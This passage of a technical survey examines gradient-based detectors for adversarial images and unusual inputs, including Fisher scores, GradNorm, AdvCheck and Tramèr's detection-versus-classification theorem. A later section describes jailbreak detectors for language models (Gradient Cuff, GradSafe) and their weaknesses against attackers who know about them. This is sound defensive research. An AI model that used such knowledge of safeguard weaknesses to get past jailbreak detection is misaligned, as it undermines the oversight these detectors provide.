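| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.2% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Fruits-360 | 98.7% | 12.8% | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Rescaling $v$ to length 1 made little difference. The MNIST result is better than it may look, because the network still classified about half of the altered digits correctly, and Martin and Elster counted those too. The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker, although the attack there fooled the network almost every time.

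Martin and Elster compared these values with published results for other detectors, such as AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.81 on CIFAR-10 for a method that estimates the density of the training data. Those results came from other networks and attacks, so the comparison is only rough. They gave no result for the softmax probabilities alone on the same images, and the trace contains a measure of uncertainty as a factor, so it is unclear how much the rest of the trace contributed to detection. They also did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

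They also used the Fisher information to make a map of which pixels matter. Suppose that random noise affects only pixel $i$. To second order, the noise changes the expected value of $v^\top F v$, and Martin and Elster measured this effect with

$$s_i = \sum_y \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\left(v \cdot \nabla_\theta\, p_y\right)\; \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\left(v \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_y\right)$$

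The inner terms are rates of change along one direction in the weights, so they can be estimated by running the network with slightly altered weights. If the classes are merged into two, one backward pass then gives $s_i$ for all pixels. This formula omits the second derivatives with respect to $x_i$ that an exact second-order expansion would contain.

On the normal digits shown, the map was concentrated on the digit. On adversarial versions, its values were much larger and it covered only part of the digit. In one CIFAR-10 example, the network classified an altered image of an aeroplane as a bird, and the map mostly marked the end of the aeroplane. But for some fruit, the maps of the normal and altered images were similar, and the maps never matched the attacker's changes exactly. These are judgements by eye from a few examples, so the map may help someone investigate an alarm, but it has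 not been tested as a detector.

### Unusual inputs and a common scale

In *Detecting unusual input to neural networks* (2020), Martin and Elster applied the idea to inputs that differ from the training data for reasons other than an attack. They kept the score $v^\top F v$ but changed the direction to $v = -\nabla_\theta H$, where $H = -\sum_y p_y \log p_y$ is the entropy of the output probabilities. A step in this direction makes the network more certain. They argued that such a step should change the probabilities a lot if the input is unlike the training data.

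With two classes, one can work out what this score measures. If $m = z_1 - z_2$, the gradient of the entropy is $-m\,p_1 p_2 \nabla_\theta m$, and so

$$v^\top F v = m^2 \,(p_1 p_2)^3 \,\|\nabla_\theta m\|^4$$

Computed from the last layer alone, this quantity is 0.46 at $A$. It is zero on the decision boundary, where $m = 0$, and approaches zero again as either probability approaches 1. For a given $\|\nabla_\theta m\|$, it is largest when the predicted class has a probability of about 77%.

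One cannot compare a value such as 0.46 directly with an entropy. Martin and Elster put all scores on one scale by replacing each value $q(x)$ with the share of a reference set $T$ that has lower values:

$$\langle q(x) \rangle = \frac{\text{number of } x' \text{ in } T \text{ with } q(x') < q(x)}{\text{number of inputs in } T}$$

If $T$ contains 1,000 normal inputs and 930 of them score below $x$, the scaled value is 93%. This value doesn't depend on the score's units, and it lets us compare two scores at a single input, which the AUROC does not. Setting the threshold at a scaled value of 95% gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. In one example, a network wrongly classified a noisy photograph of the sea as "forest" with a probability of 97.9%, but the scaled Fisher score was 97.2%.

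Martin and Elster compared their score with the entropy of a single network and with two alternatives that need more computation. One averages the entropies over an ensemble of five separately trained networks. The other uses dropout, repeating the prediction with random units switched off each time.

| Test | Entropy | Dropout | Ensemble | Fisher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the green channel inverted | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
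| Card transactions from a range missing in training | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The figures are AUROCs. The Fisher score matched the ensemble on both tests while using only one network, but neither result is strong. Inverting the green channel reduced the network's accuracy from about 80% to 30%, so the network was usually wrong on these inputs, and the detector missed many of them.

In a third test, Martin and Elster trained a network to distinguish dogs from cats after removing half of the dog photographs, mostly those with dark backgrounds. The network classified only 1% of the removed dogs correctly. All three entropy scores had AUROCs below 0.5, so the removed photographs tended to score as more normal than the training photographs. The Fisher score's AUROC stayed well above 0.5 for much of the training but began to fall after about 15 passes through the data.

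Martin and Elster attributed the fall to the softmax. After 20 passes, the network gave its predictions on the removed photographs an average probability of about 99%, and such certainty reduces the score, as the formula above shows. They based their detailed comparison on the network after eight passes, before this happened. Someone without examples of the unusual inputs would not know when to stop training, and the accuracy on familiar data did not indicate the fall.

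### GradNorm

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, proposed GradNorm, a different weight-based score for out-of-distribution inputs. GradNorm uses the KL divergence between the uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of the $c$ classes a probability of $1/c$, and the network's output $p$. The score is the L1 norm, written $\|\cdot\|_1$, of the gradient of this divergence with respect to the last-layer weights, which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

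The derivative of $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1/c$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is therefore $(p - u)\,h^\top$, and the score factors into two parts:

$$S(x) = \left\| (p - u)\,h^\top \right\|_1 = \|h\|_1 \,\|u - p\|_1$$

The first factor is the size of the features. The second is the distance of the probabilities from uniform, which increases with confidence. Both tend to be larger for normal inputs, so a detector based on GradNorm flags inputs with low scores. With the Fisher scores, high values are suspicious.

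The GradNorm score of Huang and colleagues is the norm of a divergence's gradient with respect to the weights, not the input. At $A$, GradNorm is $3 \times 0.762 = 2.28$, and at $(20, 10)$ it is $30 \times 1 = 30$, about 13 times as large. The input gradient of the same divergence has an ordinary length of 1.9 at $A$ and 2.5 at $(20, 10)$.

| Point | Probability of class 1 | Fisher trace, last layer | GradNorm |
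|---|---|---|---|
| $A = (2, 1)$ | 0.881 | 1.05 | 2.28 |
| $(4, 2.5)$ | 0.881 | 4.67 | 4.95 |
| $(1.76, 1.32)$, on the boundary | 0.5 | 2.42 | 0 |
| $(20, 10)$ | almost 1 | 0.000002 | 30 |

Both scores rate the boundary point as more suspicious than $A$. They differ on $(4, 2.5)$, where the probabilities are the same as at $A$ but the features are larger. The Fisher trace rates this point as more suspicious than $A$, while GradNorm rates it as more normal. The point $(20, 10)$ is far outside the small network's imagined training data, yet both scores rate it as the most normal of the four. Neither score can detect an unfamiliar input that produces large features and a confident prediction.

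Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on an ImageNet classifier with four sets of out-of-distribution images: one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures. The table gives averages over the four sets, with detection rates measured at a 5% false-alarm rate. The energy score, a strong competing method at the time, is $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$.

| Score | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
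| Highest softmax probability | 0.793 | 23% |
| Energy | 0.827 | 29% |
| $\|h\|_1$ alone | 0.747 | 29% |
| $\|u - p\|_1$ alone | 0.817 | 27% |
| GradNorm | 0.863 | 45% |

The product was clearly better than either factor alone. Using the gradient with respect to all the network's weights reduced the AUROC to 0.811, and replacing the L1 norm with the L2 norm reduced it to 0.790. On CIFAR-10, the advantage over the energy score was small (0.931 compared with 0.926).

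The uniform distribution is essential to the method. Huang and colleagues also tried the ordinary loss gradient at the predicted label $y$, whose L1 norm in the last layer is $2\,\|h\|_1(1 - p_y)$. On one of the scene collections, this detected only about 5% of the images, no better than guessing, compared with 54% for GradNorm. The formula suggests that this is because normal images tend to have larger features but less uncertainty, so the two factors offset each other. The last-layer Fisher trace has the same problem, since it multiplies $\|h\|^2$ by a measure of uncertainty.

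### Whether the gradient adds anything

Because of this factorisation, GradNorm can be computed without a gradient, using the features and probabilities from one ordinary run of the network. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argued in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that these two quantities explain the success of such scores and that the gradient itself contributes nothing special.

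They compared scores on six pairings of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using one dataset for training and another as the unusual data, and then on the ImageNet test that Huang and colleagues had used. ExGrad, which they devised for the comparison, is the expected L1 norm of the gradient of $\log p_y$. In the last layer it equals $2\,\|h\|_1 (1 - \sum_k p_k^2)$, so it is closely related to the Fisher trace.

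| Score | AUROC, six small tests | AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ | 0.933 | 0.799 |
| ExGrad | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| $\|u - p\|_1$ | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| GradNorm | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| Energy | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| $\|h\|_1 \times$ energy | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On the small tests, the probabilities alone did better than any of the gradient scores, including the Fisher trace. The trace had an AUROC of 0.919 for the last layer and 0.921 for the whole network, while its uncertainty factor alone had 0.933. On ImageNet the features helped, but multiplying their size by the energy score worked better than GradNorm on all four sets of images. Igoe and colleagues raised the average to 0.917 by measuring the size of the features differently, though they chose that measure using the test images and acknowledged that the comparison was unfair. ExGrad did much worse on ImageNet than its uncertainty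 factor alone, as one would expect if large features are a sign of normal images.

Igoe and colleagues also questioned Lee and AlRegib's explanation that an unfamiliar input produces large gradients because the network would have to learn new features to handle it. If so, gradients through the whole network should be more informative than those of the last layer. To test this, Igoe and colleagues designed a score that added one training example from each class to the loss, so that reducing the loss would require a network that also worked on normal data. The whole-network version averaged an AUROC of 0.787 and the last-layer version 0.925. The entire gap comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the whole-network version was at chance; on the other two networks, both versions averaged about 0.93. The experiment therefore does not support Lee and AlRegib's explanation, but it is only weak evidence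 that including the earlier layers makes detection worse.

The objection to GradNorm in its usual form follows from algebra and is hard to dispute. The product outperforms its factors on ImageNet, which shows that combining features with probabilities is useful, but Igoe and colleagues accept this. The case is less settled for gradients through the whole network, because these depend on the earlier layers as well as on $h$ and $p$. Martin and Elster's test with the missing dogs is the best evidence here that such gradients can provide information that the output probabilities do not. But they compared their score only with entropies, so a score that also used the size of the features might have done equally well.

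### GradNorm in recent comparisons

Papers from 2025 and 2026 generally place GradNorm well below the best detectors, and its results vary widely between networks. *RankOOD* (2025) lists an average AUROC of 0.659 for GradNorm over three training sets, compared with 0.839 for the highest softmax probability. GradNorm's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 0.549, close to chance and far below the 0.931 that Huang and colleagues reported.

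The choice of unusual images may explain part of this difference. For a classifier trained on 200 ImageNet classes, *BootOOD* (2025) reports an AUROC for GradNorm of 0.728 on images similar to the training classes and 0.843 on clearly different ones. The corresponding figures for ViM, a detector that combines the logits with the part of the features outside their usual range of variation, are 0.787 and 0.913. The 0.728 figure also appears in *RankOOD*, so it probably comes from the same older benchmark in both papers and should not count as independent evidence.

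*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) retested GradNorm on newer ImageNet classifiers, averaging over five sets of unusual images. On Swin-B, a transformer, GradNorm's AUROC was 0.822, about the same as the 0.818 of the highest softmax probability. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, GradNorm detected only 24% of the unusual images, while the softmax score detected 39%. On ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, GradNorm's AUROC was 0.396, so it tended to rate unusual images as more normal than ordinary ones. The softmax score still had an AUROC of 0.743 on that network, which suggests that the size of the features was misleading there. Hassan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they used GradNorm's published code and settings.

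Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on four training sets. For each combination of training set and type of unusual image, they identified a leading group of scores that did not differ statistically significantly from one another. On convolutional networks, this group usually included the energy score and Liu and Qin's fDBD. On transformers pretrained on other images, GradNorm reached the leading group once, when a classifier of small ImageNet pictures was tested on unusual images very different from them.

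GradNorm became more competitive when Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier computed it after removing the part of each image's features that lay outside the main directions of variation for its predicted class. It then reached the leading group in four cases on the transformers, the clearest gain for any score there. Because GradNorm uses only $h$ and $p$, its performance depends heavily on how a particular network arranges its features, so a good result on one network is a poor guide to how well it will work on another.

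## Detecting adversarial examples by their sensitivity

Several detectors flag an input as adversarial when a gradient at that input is unusually large. A threshold on the gradient's size separates adversarial inputs from normal ones if three premises are true: an attack that searches for the smallest successful change stops just past the decision boundary, the gradient of the loss or of the probabilities is large near the boundary, and normal inputs lie farther away and so have smaller gradients.

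### Testing the premises on the small network

The score is the norm of the loss gradient at the predicted label. For two classes, this is $(1-p)\,\|\nabla(z_1 - z_2)\|$, where $p$ is the predicted class's probability. The table shows the point $A = (2, 1)$ as an attacker moves it straight towards the boundary and then beyond it.

| Distance moved from $A$ | Predicted class | Logit margin | Score |
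|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Just over 0.4 | 2 | Almost 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.89 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 4 | 0.09 |

The score rises fourfold if the attacker stops just past the boundary. It stays the same if the attacker moves the input twice as far as necessary, and drops below the original input's score if the attacker moves it further. So the detector works only if the attacker stops early, and an attacker who can make a larger change has no reason to stop early.

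The premise about gradients near the boundary holds only if the gradient of the logit gap doesn't shrink enough to cancel the rise in $1-p$, which reaches one half at the boundary. For a normal input with a top probability of 99.9%, $1-p$ rises 500-fold on the way to the boundary, so the gap's gradient would have to shrink 500-fold to cancel the rise. At $A$, where the network is less confident, a fourfold reduction would be enough. The premise fails completely where neither of the small network's inputs is positive, because the two classes tie there but the gradient is zero.

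The argument does not require normal inputs to be far from the decision boundary. Suppose that at some normal input the logit margin is 10 and its gradient has length 50. The linearised distance to the boundary is only 0.2, half the distance at $A$, but $1-p$ is about 0.000045, so the score is 0.002, far below the 0.60 at $A$. Normal inputs can therefore be close to the boundary and still have tiny loss gradients if their logit margins are large, as they usually are for a confident classifier. This helps the detector, but it also means that much of the score may reflect confidence, which the softmax probabilities already provide.

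### A detector trained on loss gradients

Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, worked out the argument for any number of classes. If $a$ is the predicted class, the loss gradient at the predicted label is a weighted sum:

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_a) = \sum_{b \ne a} p_b\, \nabla(z_b - z_a), \qquad p_b = \frac{1}{e^{z_a - z_b} + \sum_{k \ne a} e^{z_k - z_b}}$$

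As the input approaches the boundary with class $b$, the gap $z_a - z_b$ shrinks and the weight $p_b$ grows. Li and colleagues concluded that inputs near the boundary usually have larger loss gradients. This is plausible but does not follow from the formula alone, because the vectors $\nabla(z_b - z_a)$ also change with the input and can partly cancel when several classes have appreciable probability.

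They tested the idea on a digit classifier, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 84% accuracy, and a classifier for 20 ImageNet classes. For each image they computed the input gradient of the loss at the predicted label. They then trained a small network to distinguish the gradients of normal images from those of adversarial ones. They expected this network to learn little more than the gradient's norm and a threshold, although it received the whole gradient and could have used other patterns.

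Three of their attacks (DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and DDN) search for the smallest successful change, measured by its Euclidean length. The other two keep the change to each pixel within a fixed limit. Goodfellow's method makes the whole change in one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and moves the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. Targeted attacks try to produce a particular wrong class, while untargeted attacks succeed with any wrong class. The table gives the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 against uninformed attackers.

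| Attack | Gradient detector | Pixel detector | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| DDN, untargeted | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| DDN, targeted | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Goodfellow's method | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PGD, untargeted | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PGD, targeted | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

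The gradient detector did very well against attacks that minimise the change to the image and much worse against PGD, which can keep changing the image well past the boundary until it reaches its budget. Targeted PGD was probably the hardest to detect because it keeps raising the probability of one wrong class, while an untargeted attack may leave the probability divided among several. Goodfellow's method takes a single step using only the gradient at the original image, so it may not move far into another class. Results on the other two datasets were similar, with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.71 for targeted PGD and at least 0.98 for every minimal attack. The high AUROCs for minimal attacks suggest that the gap's gradient seldom shrank enough near the boundary to spoil the score.

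Li and colleagues group the attacks by how they measure the size of a change, but an experiment by Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, suggests that the stopping rule matters more. They ran two versions of an attack that repeats Goodfellow's method in small steps, with the same limit on how much each pixel could change. One version stopped as soon as the label changed, and the other always completed 10 steps. They measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which also tends to be large when the network is uncertain. On photographs from two CIFAR-10 classes, 93% of the images from the early-stopping version had a larger gradient norm than their originals, compared with only 2% from the 10-step version. On MNIST, the shares were 98% and 64%.

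The effect did not appear in the third dataset, which describes Android apps by yes-or-no features. The shares there were 44% and 50%, so the adversarial apps did not usually have larger gradients, even when the attack stopped early.

### The pixel detector and the repair of flagged images

To catch the attacks that the gradient detector missed, Li and colleagues trained a second detector, a convolutional network that takes the image as its input. It caught the fixed-budget attacks almost perfectly, because they change the pixels enough to leave a visible pattern. Against the minimal attacks on CIFAR-10, it was no better than guessing. For each image, the combined detector uses the more confident of the two, meaning the one whose probability is farther from one half. Li and colleagues describe this rule in terms of entropy, which is equivalent when there are only two possible answers.

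The combination had an AUROC of at least 0.98 against every attack on all three datasets. However, both detectors were trained on labelled adversarial images, which a defender may not have for a new kind of attack. Li and colleagues did not compare the gradient detector with the highest softmax probability, so it is unclear how much the gradient improved detection over confidence alone.

When the combined detector flags an image, a further step tries to recover the right label. It computes the derivative of the detector's loss with respect to each pixel and treats pixels with large derivatives as suspect. In a preliminary test, setting the top 5% of these pixels to zero reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to 64%. Setting the top 10% to zero reduced it only to about 79%, apparently because this also removed information that the classifier needed.

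The final method therefore either keeps each suspect pixel's value or replaces it with a random value typical of the image, choosing between the two at random. Li and colleagues made many randomized versions of adversarial images this way and used them to retrain a copy of the classifier, which then classifies only the flagged images. The original classifier still classifies the rest, so the repair step affects a normal image only if the detector flags it by mistake.

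On CIFAR-10, this gave an accuracy of 74% to 77% on images altered by PGD or a minimal attack, and 64% on those altered by Goodfellow's method. The unprotected classifier got at most 24% right on any of them. Accuracy on normal images fell from 86% to 82%. PixelDefend, an earlier method that cleans images with a generative model, did about as well against the minimal attacks, with 71% to 75%, but only 30% to 62% against the fixed-budget ones. (The abstract claims a recovered accuracy of up to 89% on CIFAR-10, which is well above the figures in the paper's own table.)

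### Li and colleagues' informed attackers

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detectors. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong and the detector did not flag it. On CIFAR-10, five of the eight attacks succeeded more than half the time against the gradient detector alone. Against the combined detector, targeted DDN succeeded every time, and the other seven attacks succeeded on 0% to 46% of images.

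The researchers counted an attacker as failing if the success rate was below 50%. This standard is generous to the defence because an attacker can choose the method that works best. By that measure, the success rates were 100% on CIFAR-10, 94% on MNIST and 49% on the ImageNet classes.

Li and colleagues replied that the successful attacks needed larger changes. This is a good defence of the MNIST result, where the average length of the change rose from 0.79 to 10.25. Tramèr (2021) points out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that even a length of 8.9 is much more than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could turn one digit into another.

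On CIFAR-10, however, the length rose only from 0.45 to 0.62. A length of 0.62, spread evenly over an image, is a change of about 3 brightness levels out of 255. Li and colleagues reported that this attack took 40 hours for 10,000 images, compared with one hour without a detector. Forty hours works out to about 14 seconds per image, which would not deter someone who needs only one image to get through.

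### The direction of the gradient and the gradient at a hidden layer

Since some attacks leave the gradient small, Dhaliwal and Shintre also looked at its direction. They began with influence functions, which estimate how much leaving out a particular training example would change the loss at a test input. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so they replaced it with the dot product of two weight gradients, one at the test input and one at the training example. For a fixed training example, this product depends on the norm of the test input's gradient and the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is close to 1 if learning from either example would move the weights in nearly the same direction.

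On MNIST, nearly every normal digit had a cosine close to 1 with some training example. For at least 93% of the adversarial digits, the highest cosine was lower than for the original, even when the attack continued past the boundary. A detector trained on these cosines had AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 against uninformed attackers on all three datasets. When Dhaliwal and Shintre left one attack out of the detector's training and tested on it, accuracy was above 93% in every case except the MNIST version that completed all its steps, where it was 78%.

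They tested a simpler detector, with one threshold on the norm and one on the best cosine, against informed attackers. Its AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.96 on MNIST, although the attackers had to make much larger changes than before. On the two CIFAR-10 classes it was between 0.50 and 0.59, so the detector was almost useless. The abstract mentions only the MNIST figures for the method's resistance to informed attackers.

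In *AdvCheck*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023) used the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the values in a hidden layer. They added random noise to normal images until the classifier got them wrong, which gave them examples of suspicious gradients without running an attack. They then trained a small network to separate 200 to 300 of these gradients from those of 10 to 15 normal images. Across six classifiers and eight kinds of attack, it detected between 93% and 100% of adversarial images and accepted at least 95% of normal ones. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, it also detected up to 97% of ordinary errors and of images with simulated bad weather.

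Chen and colleagues found gradients up to a thousand times larger for adversarial images than for normal ones. They define these as gradients of the score before the softmax, but that is hard to reconcile with the results. In a standard ResNet20, one of their networks, a single linear layer follows the hidden layer they used. The gradient of a logit with respect to that hidden layer is therefore a row of weights, identical for every image with the same predicted label. A thousandfold difference makes more sense if they differentiated the probability, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the classifier is confident. In that case, AdvCheck too may mainly measure confidence.

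It is also surprising that AdvCheck caught nearly all images altered by PGD, since Li and colleagues' gradient detector did so poorly against that attack. Chen and colleagues report the maximum change each attack could make but not the change it actually made, so their attacks may have stopped soon after crossing the decision boundary. They also made the adversarial images from training images, on which classifiers are often especially confident, and this could have widened the difference in sensitivity between original and altered images. When they tested attackers who knew about the detector, it still caught 82% to 96% of the altered images. That attack ran for only 10 rounds, though Chen and colleagues say that more rounds did not help it.

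### When closeness to the boundary is a sign of a normal image

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, reverse part of the near-boundary argument. They cite others' theoretical work, which holds that almost every natural image with many pixels lies close to the boundary with other classes. But random noise rarely changes such an image's label, so the directions that lead quickly across the boundary must be rare. A normal image should therefore keep its label under random noise, but an attack should easily push it into another class.

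Their detector checks both properties. It adds Gaussian noise to the image and treats a large change in the probabilities as suspicious. It also runs its own attack on the image and treats it as suspicious if changing the label takes many gradient steps. The noise check resembles that of Roth and colleagues, but uses the size of the change in the probabilities instead of the average shift in the logits.

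The two checks are meant to be hard for an attacker to pass together. An image that has only just crossed the boundary tends to change its label back when the detector adds noise. To make the image stable under noise, an attacker has to move it deeper into the wrong class, and pushing it out again then takes too many steps. Yu and colleagues saw this trade-off on ImageNet, where the number of steps rose as informed attackers began to pass the noise check.

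The detector caught about 98% of ImageNet images from uninformed attackers who could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 5% false-alarm rate. For informed attackers with a limit of 0.1, enough to distort many images visibly, it caught 49% in the worst case with a 20% false-alarm rate, and 26% with a 10% rate. This is far from reliable, but an earlier detector that compares predictions before and after simplifying the image caught almost none of the informed attackers' images.

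On CIFAR-10, the worst-case detection rate at 10% false alarms was 19%. Yu and colleagues say this is because neither of their assumptions holds there. Their CIFAR-10 classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet one, and the smaller images lie comparatively far from the boundary. They recommend using the detector only where both assumptions hold. The detector also takes about five seconds to check a normal image.

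So Li and colleagues treat signs of closeness to the boundary as suspicious, while Yu and colleagues are suspicious of signs of distance from it. Both can be right because they assume different attackers. In the small network, $A$ is 0.4 from the boundary. A minimal attack leaves the altered input almost on the boundary, and a move of 1.2 leaves it 0.8 away on the other side. The first distance is below the normal value and the second is above it, so a single threshold cannot catch both attacks. Flagging both extremes would still miss a move of 0.8, which leaves the altered input exactly as far from the boundary as $A$ was.

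The loss gradient depends heavily on the logit margin, while the number of steps is meant to reflect distance to the decision boundary. An ImageNet photograph can have a large margin that shrinks quickly toward the boundary, so its loss gradient is tiny even though the boundary is close. If normal photographs do lie near the boundary, this would explain how Li and colleagues could get AUROCs of 0.98 or more against minimal attacks on ImageNet classes.

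One weakness of counting steps is that a high count can result from a flat loss as well as from a distant decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues found that their attack needed very many steps to push normal images into any other class, because the network's probabilities were so close to 0 and 1.

Results for the same method also vary a lot between tests. When Li and colleagues ran Yu and colleagues' detector on their ImageNet classes, it had an AUROC of 0.54 against untargeted PGD, barely better than chance. The two groups used different networks and attack settings, and neither result reliably predicts how well the detector would work on a third network.

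### Proposed uses in vehicles and chatbots

Beise, Schroder and colleagues (2022) proposed a gradient check for vehicle sensors in *Method And System For Processing Neural Network Predictions*, a US patent application by the Luxembourg company IEE. The sensors include a radar that detects a baby left in the car, cameras that monitor the driver or recognize hand gestures, and systems that detect cyclists outside.

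The application describes two quantities. One is the norm of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input. The other is the norm of the gradient of the training objective with respect to the weights, evaluated at the current input and output. Like Martin and Elster, the inventors treat a large weight gradient as a sign that the input is unlike the training data. A system can use either quantity or a weighted sum of the two, and it can take several successive inputs into account. If the result reaches a threshold, the system does one of the following:

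- keeps the prediction and waits for the next one to confirm or contradict it;
- rejects the prediction and takes no action on it;
- stops and issues a warning;
- asks a person to approve the prediction.

Waiting for the next frame is a sensible response to a brief disturbance, but it would not help against a lasting one, such as a sticker on a road sign. False alarms also limit how the system can respond. If a camera delivers 30 frames a second and the check wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises about 18 false alarms a minute, and stopping the system each time would make it unusable.

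The application does not specify whether the network's output means logits or probabilities. This matters because in the small network the logit gradient is the same at $A$ and at its altered copies. If the network predicts a number, such as a distance, and was trained to minimise the squared error, using its own output as the correct answer makes both the error and the weight gradient zero for every input. For classification, the system can avoid this by using the predicted label in place of the probabilities. Beise and colleagues report no test results, and a patent application is not evidence that any vehicle uses the method.

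Researchers have also used gradients in language models to detect requests for harmful content and "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. *Gradient Cuff* (2024) defines a refusal loss, which reflects how readily the model refuses a prompt, and checks first the value of this loss and then the norm of its gradient. In tests with six kinds of jailbreak on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, two open models that are now several generations old, it detected jailbreaks better than existing defences without rejecting too many harmless prompts.

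*GradSafe* (2024) uses gradients with respect to the model's weights. It compares a new prompt's gradient with a reference gradient from a few known examples, using only the weights whose gradients show a consistent pattern for unsafe prompts. This is similar to Dhaliwal and Shintre's comparison of gradient directions. The method needs no further training of the language model, and it outperformed models fine-tuned for the task. The paper acknowledges that publishing the detector may help attackers evade it.

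A year later, *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) identified a weakness in that comparison. Cosine similarity depends on the signs of the entries, so two gradients can have large entries in the same places and still appear unrelated. The cosine similarity of $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$, for example, is $-0.28$. The revised method ignores the signs, which lets it use a wider range of weights, and compares each prompt with both safe and unsafe references. This improves the measurement but does not address attackers who know about the detector. Such methods should also be evaluated on more than AUROC, because the prompt detector that Tehabsim and colleagues describe missed nearly all of one family of attacks despite a high AUROC.

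### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Many detectors that worked well against attackers unaware of them have failed against attackers who knew about them. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this had happened to almost all known methods, and Tramèr cites later re-evaluations that completely broke more detectors. He also proved a theorem that helps explain these failures.

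Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier with one additional output, "reject". The detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ for a normal input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the right label or rejects. Rejecting $x$ itself counts as an error, so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting everything. The theorem states that anyone with a detector that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ for at least the same share of inputs. Given a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

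1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search for any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to reach $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search will still find an accepted input, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find another accepted input $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality $x'$ is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$, so its label must also be right. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct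 half as many.

The search in the second step is far too slow for a real network, so the theorem does not provide a practical classifier. The theorem still matters because the construction needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers today more than a shortage of computing power does, and that nobody knows how to make them much more robust by using more computation on each input. If he is right, a claim of very robust detection is as surprising as a claim of very robust classification at half the distance, though the theorem does not prove that either is impossible.

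He used this to check 14 published detectors. If $D$ is the detection rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate and $E$ the classifier's error rate on normal inputs, then the share of inputs for which the detector is robust is at least

$$1 - F - (1 - D) - E$$

For a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues, the implied share was 75% at a distance of 2.9. The best available classifier was robust for 30% of images at half that distance. Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than any that existed, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. The main reason for these implausible results is that most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

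The noise test of Roth and colleagues was one of the two exceptions, with an implied 66% compared with 79% for the best classifier. It was still criticised later, so a claim that passes this check can be wrong. Yu and colleagues' detector only just exceeded the best classifier, with 7% compared with 5%. Its figure is low because it detected only 49% of attacks in the worst case, and the 20% false alarms and the classifier's ordinary errors reduce the figure further.

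Tramèr's survey predates AdvCheck, but the same calculation applies. For PGD on one CIFAR-10 classifier, AdvCheck reports a detection rate of 99.85%, no false alarms and an error rate of 9%, which imply a robust share of about 91%. If the attack used its full limit of 0.3 per pixel, a classifier with 91% accuracy against changes of 0.15 should exist. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 44% accuracy against changes of 0.05. It is much more likely that stronger attacks would get past AdvCheck, or that the attacks in the test used only a small part of their limit.

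For certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof, results on the two tasks match closely. The best certified classifier in the survey was robust for 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector was robust for 37% at 8/255.

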